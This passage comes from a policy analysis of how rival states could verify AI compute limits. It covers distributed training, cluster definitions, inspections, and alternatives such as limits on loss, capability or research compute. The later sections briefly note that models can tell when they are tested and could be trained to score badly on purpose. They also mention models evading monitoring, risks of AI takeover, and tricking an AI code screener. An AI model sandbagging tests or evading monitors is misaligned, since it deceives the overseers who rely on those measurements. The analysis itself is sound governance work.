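Over the ordinary internet, slow links are a much greater obstacle. If home computers trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and exchanged all their adjustments after every step, they would need about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Developers therefore let participants work alone for longer and send each other less, which makes the model somewhat worse. Going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, the loss with 10,000 participants would be

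1.5^(log 10,000 ÷ log 8) ≈ 6

The run would then need six times as much compute to produce an equally good model. This is a real handicap under a FLOP limit, because a spread-out run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model only as good as one from a central run of about 1.7 × 10^25. But the calculation extrapolates from a measurement on eight participants to 10,000, and methods are improving.

The largest training run over the internet publicly reported by March 2026 was Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants joined at some point and that up to 20 contributed at once, each with eight or more of Nvidia's B200 chips. The chips spent 94.5% of the time computing and the rest waiting for data. The model scored 67.1%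 on a common test of general knowledge, slightly ahead of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

The 94.5% leaves out other losses, such as those from chips running below full speed. A run on weaker hardware was less efficient. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 participants, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. They got 63% as much training out of their computing power as a central cluster of H100s would have.

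Whether these runs threaten a treaty depends on the treaty's compute limit. Covenant-72B used about 1/200 of a 10^26 FLOP limit but almost half of a 10^24 FLOP limit. The smaller model took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to require approval under the draft by Scher and colleagues. That model's participants used mostly consumer hardware, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. In late 2025 they were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest frontier runs, and catching up would take more than five years even if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that the networks used for such runs can gather enough chips to catch up this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, reached a peak of 2.4 ×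 10^18 FLOP/s, about as much as 6,000 H100s at the speed assumed above. A network of that size could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

This forecast concerns volunteers and small companies. Many of them recruit participants openly, so A could learn about their runs by joining. A government already has chips, so it does not need volunteers. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to keep using a few large data centres while large runs are legal, but think a state breaking a ban might well spread the work over more sites. Inspectors may therefore have to monitor even data centres with about 5,000 chips.

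*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats distributed training as a threat to the whole approach, since most monitoring proposals assume that frontier training takes place in large, identifiable data centres. It cites Mueller, a sceptic, who argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require control over all such infrastructure. It warns that if distributed training keeps growing, outsiders' ability to detect frontier runs physically could erode within a decade. The reported runs support this worry for a limit of 10^24, but much less so for 10^26, which an internet run would need 200 times the compute of Covenant-72B to reach.

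### What counts as one cluster?

Suppose B divides a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP equally between ten data centres. Each performs 2 × 10^25, so none exceeds a limit of 10^26 per building. Inspectors would catch the run if they counted all the compute used to produce the model's weights, but they also need a rule for choosing which sites to monitor before any such total exists.

Scher and colleagues provide one with their definition of a covered chip cluster. Chips belong to the same cluster if any of the following is true:

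- they are in the same place;
- the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total;
- they work together over a network of any speed.

A cluster is covered, and its owner must declare it, if its combined computing speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which is about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s or 1,280 gigabytes. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building are covered, as is a single GB200 rack. Each of B's ten data centres would be covered, and they would also count as one cluster while they shared a run.

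The draft uses 25 gigabits per second because data centres commonly have connections that fast and almost no homes do. The figure of 16 H100s is meant to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100s would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP at the table's speed, or two years under the draft's faster assumptions.

The first version of the definition counted only computing speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains why the drafters added memory. The treaty already banned secret runs over many small sites, because chips that work together count as a cluster. But an inspector who found one small site would have struggled to prove that it belonged to a larger network. MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of such a violation and requires five times as many sites, each of which inspectors or whistleblowers might discover. The estimate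 comes from a simulation that extends published experiments to much larger runs, and MIRI had not yet published the full study.

The definition would have covered Covenant-72B. Eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s, so each participant would have had to register its hardware even if it were not networked with the others. The draft also bans research into distributed training that would make it possible to develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. The ban could slow further progress, but it could not undo the release of the methods and model that Lidin and colleagues have already made public.

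The definition's threshold of 16 H100s is far below the size of anything a satellite can find. Scher and colleagues admit that the search becomes difficult below about 100 chips and expect it to be challenging at their own threshold. For sites that small, A would depend mostly on B's declarations and its own ability to check them.

### What declarations and inspections add

Under the draft, each state registers the location, type, number and connections of the chips in its covered clusters, with serial numbers where they exist. It updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, it reports the training code, the data and the expected total compute. The table compares these disclosures with what A could learn by itself.

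| What A needs to know | From outside | Through declarations and inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a site exists | Usually, above about 10 MW | Yes, if B declared it |
| How many chips it holds | A rough estimate from power and cooling | A count that inspectors can check against serial numbers |
| Whether several sites work together | Rarely | Declared connections and measurements of network traffic |
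| Whether the chips are training a model | Hardly ever | Code, data and reruns of declared work |
| Whether B has undeclared chips | Partly, from sales records and human sources | By comparing the register with production records, and by inspecting suspected sites |

Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors can rule out a violation without checking every operation. The owner records what its chips did, inspectors verify part of the record, and the owner then shows that the unverified time is too short for a forbidden run. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and a run of 10^24 about 690,000. A site with 10,000 H100s has about 88 million chip-hours in a year. Inspectors can rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP at that site by verifying a quarter of those hours, but they have to verify more than 99% to rule out a run of 10^24.

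Distributed training makes this much more demanding, because unverified hours at different sites can add up to one run. Suppose B has 1.12 million chips, the number Epoch AI attributed to China, and each performs like an H100. Inspectors would then have to verify more than 99% of B's chip-hours to rule out even a run of 10^26 FLOP.

The register also has to be nearly complete. If it omitted 1% of those chips, the missing 11,000 could perform 10^26 operations in about 260 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Comparing production, sales and declarations might show that chips are missing, even if it doesn't show where they are.

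Inspectors could then visit a suspected site. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives them access within 24 hours of approval, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. It allows at most 20 of these inspections a year in any one country, unless the Executive Council changes the number. The world has thousands of small data centres, so inspectors would need a lead from records or a whistleblower to find a hidden one. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families protection and asylum.

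If A and B cannot agree on inspections, they can limit only what each can detect from outside. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. For AI, outside observation might support a limit of 10^26 for now, but it would be a poor basis for a limit of 10^24.

With inspections, an unregistered cluster is easier to prove than a completed run because inspectors can count the chips. The draft also forbids states from interfering with each other's satellites or deliberately hiding things from them, as several nuclear treaties did. A could therefore show that B had violated the agreement without knowing what the chips had computed, but it might still misjudge B's purpose. Intelligence agencies and armed forces keep data centres secret for reasons unrelated to training AI, which is why the draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. Leaving such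 a site off its register would put B in breach, but A would not know whether B had trained anything there.

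## Can the line be lowered, or another measure used instead?

If algorithms keep improving, A and B could lower their limit of 10^26 FLOP every year, restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training, or limit something other than the compute of a training run. Researchers and AI companies proposed several such measures in late 2026, mostly as rules for American companies. Such rules can rely on auditors, courts and a government with authority over the companies, but an agreement between rival states has none of these.

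For a reciprocal promise, A needs a quantity it can measure inside B early enough to respond before B has a dangerous model. B should not be able to keep the number low while its models get stronger, and the number should still mean about the same thing in a few years. The table briefly compares each option with these requirements.

| Option | Can a rival measure it? | Does it act before the capability exists? | How could a developer game it? | How does it age? |
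|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute limit | Less well with each cut | Yes | Inference, distillation, hidden sites | Needs a new cut every year or so |
| Limit on research | Poorly, for small experiments | Yes, earliest of all | Calling the research something else | Slowly, until AI does the research |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Only with access to the model | Mostly | Worsening the loss on purpose | Misses gains from post-training |
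| Limit on measured capability | Yes, for released models | Rarely | Scoring badly on purpose | Tests become too easy |
| Cap on the share of compute for research | Only with audited records | It delays the capability | Misclassifying work, renting chips elsewhere | Weakens as total compute grows |
| Compute crossing as grounds for inspection | Roughly from outside, then by inspection | Yes, if the run stops meanwhile | Staying below the inspection line | Like a compute limit, but easier to lower |

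### Lowering the limit

To keep a given capability out of reach, the states would have to divide the limit each year by that year's growth in algorithmic efficiency. If they planned for a threefold annual gain and the true gain was sixfold, the limit would be eight times too high after three years. The opposite mistake would make it eight times too low and ban many harmless models.

Existing rules differ in who may change the threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if either asks for more time. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the Legislature amend SB 53. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues allows the quickest changes. Its technical body proposes new thresholds to the Executive Council,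 but if waiting would be dangerous, the head of that body can change a threshold immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Because the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could block approval of an emergency cut.

The Commission and the Legislature also make rules for companies, which cannot veto them, whereas states can usually veto rules that would bind them. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is an exception, since its parties can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that also binds those who voted against. This works in a treaty with nearly 200 parties, but in a treaty between two rivals a majority requires both, so each would still have a veto.

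A and B could avoid voting by writing the formula into the treaty, so that the limit falls automatically as measured efficiency rises, but they would then argue about how to measure efficiency. Central estimates of the yearly gain range from about threefold to ninefold, depending partly on which older method analysts use for comparison. A fixed schedule of cuts would leave less to argue about, but when signing, B would have to accept future limits without knowing how burdensome they would be.

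Lowering the limit also creates a problem for training runs already under way. Suppose B's developers start a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP in January and the limit falls to 5 × 10^25 in March. If the treaty exempts runs already started, developers will start their largest runs just before each cut, much as the United States rushed to conduct its largest nuclear tests before the 150-kiloton limit applied. If the treaty doesn't exempt them, B loses two months' work to a rule that didn't exist when the run began, and may well say it never consented to that rule.

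Each cut to the limit also covers more developers, because a run a tenth the size costs about a tenth as much and many more organisations can afford it. Smaller runs fit on sites that satellites miss. Lowering the limit therefore keeps it tied to the same level of capability but makes compliance harder for a rival to verify.

### Restricting research into better algorithms

A compute limit would need to be lowered less often if algorithmic efficiency grew more slowly. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research for this reason. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) examines how governments could check that nobody was doing the banned research, but it leaves open which research to ban. Negotiators would find that difficult to decide, because a method that helps engineers understand a model may also help them improve it.

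Small experiments are the main problem. Scher cites an investigation of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations in total. Eight H100s running at 40% of peak speed would finish such a project in under four days. Eight is also only half the number that the treaty draft lets people own without registering, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

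However, many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, and the most valuable innovations of the past decade saved most of their compute at large scale. B's researchers would eventually have to test their ideas in larger runs, which inspectors have a better chance of seeing. Inspectors enforcing a research ban might therefore detect an attempt to use a new technique even if they had missed its invention.

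The number of people to watch is manageable for now. Scher estimates thousands if only technical staff at the leading companies count, and tens of millions if every software engineer does, with tens of thousands as a reasonable middle figure. The paper lists 28 ways to check on them or make violations less likely. Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, search warrants and sting operations are among those aimed at secret projects. At declared companies, inspectors could work full-time on site, review research plans before the work starts, and screen code with an AI that reports only whether the code breaks the rules. This screening would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would have to ensure that the AI received all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

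Many of the precedents come from inside one country, which makes them weaker for a treaty. The US nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at American power plants since 1978. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In both cases the government wants to know the truth, but B's government would be very unlikely to reward a citizen for exposing its own secret laboratory, so the informant would need asylum abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention does let member states demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse, but no state has ever demanded one.

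Even a ban that some researchers evade might slow research a good deal. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would reduce the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10%, and the logarithm of efficiency grew in proportion to effort, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would shrink to 1.2-fold. The compute needed for a given capability would then take about 13 years to fall tenfold, compared with 15 months before the ban. The remaining researchers would probably pursue the best ideas, so a tenth of the effort would probably produce more than a tenth of the progress. If progress were instead proportional to the square root of effort, the yearly gain would be about 1.8-fold and a tenfold fall would take about four years.

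That estimate barely applies to a government that runs the illegal project itself, because it wouldn't prosecute its own researchers. AI could also undo much of the benefit. Once AI systems do most AI research, B can copy them, and small ones may run on ordinary consumer hardware. Scher points out that inspectors could monitor AI systems far more intrusively than people without raising the same legal objections, but this helps only when they know where the systems are.

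### A limit on pretraining loss

States could avoid the problem of falling compute requirements by limiting how well a pre-trained model predicts text, as measured by its pretraining loss, however little compute its training used. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a rule of this kind for AI companies in November 2026. Developers would agree on common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

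The loss comes from the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.70 means a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing each time between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities to appear at an OpenAI loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage at length and gives an example of a milestone, a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

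The loss of OpenAI's models is falling quickly toward that range. Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham at METR, fitted a trend to 13 of the models and found that the decline sped up in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate and less than 14 months at the new one. The later trend covers less than a year of models, and it may look different on other data because OpenAI measured all the models on text from its own codebase.

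With a loss limit, developers could stop early, before post-training makes a model useful. They watch the loss during training and, as Kaplan of Anthropic notes, can use it to forecast how strong the model will be after pre-training. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers loss to compute alone as a basis for pacing, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from greater efficiency.

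#### Different tokenizers

Davidmanheim objects that loss per token depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so each token is easier to predict and the loss per token is lower. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 180 on the same passage. If the first splits it into 200 tokens and the second into 270, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.67, and a rule against losses below 0.70 would stop only the second model.

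OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy, and the arithmetic is, since dividing by characters gives both models 0.18. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint is that rivals should not have to explain why a proposed rule needs changing before it is fair to them. States would object to this even more strongly than companies. They would also have to choose the test text, and a mostly English collection would produce different results from a mostly Chinese one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared test for all the leading companies. An agreement between states would need a third party that both Washington and Beijing consider reasonable, which would take longer to find.

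#### Making the number worse

Companies normally want good scores, but under a loss limit they would benefit from bad ones. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns Z zero probability, so its loss on any text containing that letter is infinite.

An auditor would notice that, but a developer could more subtly replace a tenth of each prediction with random guessing. This would multiply the probability of the right token by about 0.9 and raise the loss by about −ln(0.9), or 0.105. That would hide eight months of progress at the recent pace, and the developer could remove the guessing whenever it used the model. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argues that changes in training can also worsen the loss at almost no cost without weakening the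 model. Davidmanheim still thinks the loss of a pre-trained model is harder to manipulate than most other measures.

Auditors could read the training code and data, and train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They would also have to judge honest changes that make the old measure unsuitable, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. In an agreement between states A and B, an auditor from A would need access to B's secret base model and the code that produced it, because A can't work out the loss from satellite images or from the finished product that customers use.

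#### Progress that nobody uses

Under a compute limit, better algorithms let developers train stronger models immediately. Under a loss limit, developers can keep making their methods more efficient but may not use them to train a better base model, so unused progress accumulates. Larsen and colleagues warn that other developers could steal this progress, and that a company that broke the rule could return close to its old trend. Lorica reports that Anthropic has the same worry.

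This is a serious problem for a reciprocal promise. If efficiency improved sixfold a year for two years under the limit, B could leave the agreement and run its old clusters with methods 36 times as efficient. The gain from defecting would therefore grow every month that both sides complied. A treaty could reduce that gain by also restricting research, but small experiments are difficult to check.

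#### Why the AI Futures Project still favours it

The limit also does not restrict post-training, and models with almost the same loss can differ greatly in ability. Larsen and colleagues think post-training may already be able to turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit. The limit would also encourage more reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks on which its models practise) and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

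Larsen and colleagues would still welcome Pachocki's rule as it stands, if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They argue that unused progress makes a slowdown harmful only if the harm from the later catch-up outweighs the benefit of the time gained. They expect people to notice blatant cheating, after which the industry could improve the standard. They accept that leaving out post-training makes the rule incomplete, but think a first standard could make further limits easier to add. They would much prefer the rule with a limit on pre-training research.

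This argument is reasonable for a voluntary standard among companies, which can revise it in a few months. It is much weaker for a treaty, because states would have to renegotiate after every discovery of cheating, and by then the cheater might already have its model. To avoid comparing companies, states could limit each developer's improvement from its own baseline, for example to a fall of 0.05 on a fixed test. But the developer that was ahead when the agreement began would stay ahead, which B might not accept.

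### A limit on measured capability

Alongside the loss, Kaplan would track the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last matters most to him because he wants limits that prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. A capability limit covers gains from both post-training and better algorithms, so it avoids the main weaknesses of limits on compute and loss.

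A can also measure capability fairly precisely, at least for models that B has released. Ten times as much training compute adds roughly 9 points on Epoch AI's capability index, so an error of 2 points corresponds to a factor of about 1.7 in compute. For the seven OpenAI and Anthropic models compared earlier, from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI's scores differ from Anthropic's by at most 2 points. The two indices probably use much the same method and data, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. Still, A could run such tests itself with only a user account, and outside estimates of training compute often have larger errors.

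A would find it harder to test unreleased models, which it would fear most. Tests also come late, which is why MIRI's drafters prefer to limit compute. Developers can test saved copies during training, but an ability may appear only near the end, or after someone gives the model the right tools.

The tests quickly stop being useful, and abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even in public models, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A treaty would need a body to keep writing new tests and decide how to compare their results with those of the old ones. B would have a strong incentive to dispute any new test on which its model exceeded the limit. B could also train its model to do badly whenever the model recognised a test, and some models can already tell when they are being tested.

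Access inside a company helps, though less than A would want. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers had that evidence and were still quite unsure how to interpret it.

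If an American company will not publish such evidence, it will not want Chinese inspectors to take it back to China. But METR saw the material and was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. States could copy this arrangement by letting evaluators examine everything and report only whether a model exceeds the limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Rival states would have to agree on the evaluators and accept their verdict without seeing the evidence.

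### A cap on the share of compute spent on research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting how much of a company's computing goes into making AI more capable. The limit would cover experiments with algorithms and data, the training of stronger models, and any AI systems that help with this work. It would also cover projects that improve both safety and capabilities.

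The company logs every job on its chips, recording the user, model, data and chip-hours. It sorts the jobs into categories and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities. An independent auditor checks the report. In an invented example, a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities from 66% to 20%, while the share serving customers rises from about a fifth to half.

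In a blog version of the proposal, also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI very quickly, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the time to set up a more durable regime, such as the international agreement that MIRI has drafted.

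The cap covers pre-training, post-training and research, which makes it much broader than a limit on single runs. It also slows progress without forbidding any particular capability, so A would not have to decide how dangerous B's next model was. But because the cap is a share of a company's compute, the amount it allows grows with the company's total. Cutting capabilities research from 66% to 15% of a company's compute reduces it by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's AI computing capacity recently did, capabilities research will be using as much compute as before in about a year and a half.

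Dean and Larsen concede that their basic auditing method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. They particularly worry that companies will use outside chips or misclassify research, because both can happen without any intent to deceive. If the 6% refers to total compute, a company that reports using 15% of its compute for research might really be using 21%. For a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 48 days. An error of that size hardly affects the average pace of research, but it could hide the kind of run that a treaty was meant to prevent.

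Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the figures in their safety frameworks under California's SB 53, and later in financial reports or under a law with real penalties for lying. Anthropic has already published some figures on how it allocates its compute. Rival states have no common court to punish a false report, so A would need its own people in the audit, and B would have to show them what its researchers were working on.

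Capping both countries at the same percentage would also favour the United States. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Under a 15% cap, American companies could use about 1.35 times China's entire AI compute for capabilities research. Parrack also argues from this imbalance that the United States can slow down and keep its lead, since its lead in compute is worth several years and its lead in research only a few months. That argument may persuade the United States, but China would presumably ask for a cap set in chip-hours instead.

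Company rules could still help prepare for a treaty, because audited records of chip use would make almost any later limit easier to verify. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that rules inside one country can be enough. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and Lifland reads his latest essay as suggesting that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland believes reducing the risks that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China would last, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together.

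### Using a crossing as grounds for inspection

A and B could also keep a compute threshold but change the consequence of crossing it. If B appeared to have crossed it, B would have to answer questions and admit inspectors, while A continued to keep its own promise. The parties would decide whether B had breached the agreement only after the inspection. Similarly, under EU law, crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the developer can try to rebut.

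A fixed threshold has a diplomatic advantage. A state that demands a challenge inspection is accusing another government of cheating, which may be one reason no state has ever requested one under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the treaty requires an inspection whenever an estimate exceeds an agreed number, A does not have to accuse anyone. B can also prepare for inspections as a normal part of running large clusters.

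The gain in accuracy could be large. In the earlier example, B completes ten lawful runs of 7 × 10^25 FLOP and one illegal run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, and A's estimates have a standard deviation of a factor of two. Suppose inspectors confirm 90% of illegal runs and wrongly condemn 2% of lawful ones.

| A inspects when its estimate exceeds | Expected inspections a year | Chance of confirming the illegal run | Lawful runs wrongly judged a breach, per year |
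|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 3.9 | 76% | 0.06 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 7.8 | 88% | 0.14 |

If A relied on its estimates alone and acted on any above 10^26, it would falsely accuse B about three times a year. With inspections, it would do so about once every 16 years. Lowering the inspection line to 5 × 10^25 makes it harder for an illegal run to escape detection. It also doubles the number of inspections to 7.8 a year, still well under the 20 that the draft by Scher and colleagues allows in one country. These figures depend heavily on how good the inspectors are. If B could hide the relevant records half the time, the chance of confirming the illegal run would be at most 50%, wherever the line was set.

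More efficient algorithms would make the inspection line outdated, as they would any compute threshold, but the states could lower it more easily because a developer that crosses it faces only some delay and paperwork, whereas one that crosses a ban loses the model. The treaty could also name other grounds for inspection, so that an efficient run well below the line could still be inspected. One of Scher's 28 methods is to test models for gains that a company's declared work can't explain. If B released a model far stronger than its reported compute and methods would suggest, A could ask how B had built it.

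A training run can finish before consultation and inspection are complete. Suppose A raises the alarm when a run on 100,000 H100s has reached 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and consultation and inspection together take 20 days. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would perform another 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, taking the run past 10^26. B should therefore have to halt the run, or at least stop updating the weights, until the inspectors have finished. To discourage A from using alarms just to delay B, the treaty could limit how long each halt lasts and how many A may cause in a year.

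A might also use inspections to steal B's methods, and B could refuse access with some justification if it feared this. Inspectors could instead work on B's premises and take away only a total and a list of unexplained chip-hours. They would learn less than in a full audit, but enough to check most of the count. An undeclared cluster would by itself be strong evidence of a breach, and so would deleted logs if B could not explain them.

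The treaty also needs a rule for records that are missing for innocent reasons. Suppose a storage failure destroys six weeks of logs for 10,000 H100s. The inspectors could count the missing time as training at 40% of peak speed, which would add about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to whichever run had used those chips. B would not have to admit wrongdoing, but it would lose part of its allowance, which would give it a good reason to keep backups.
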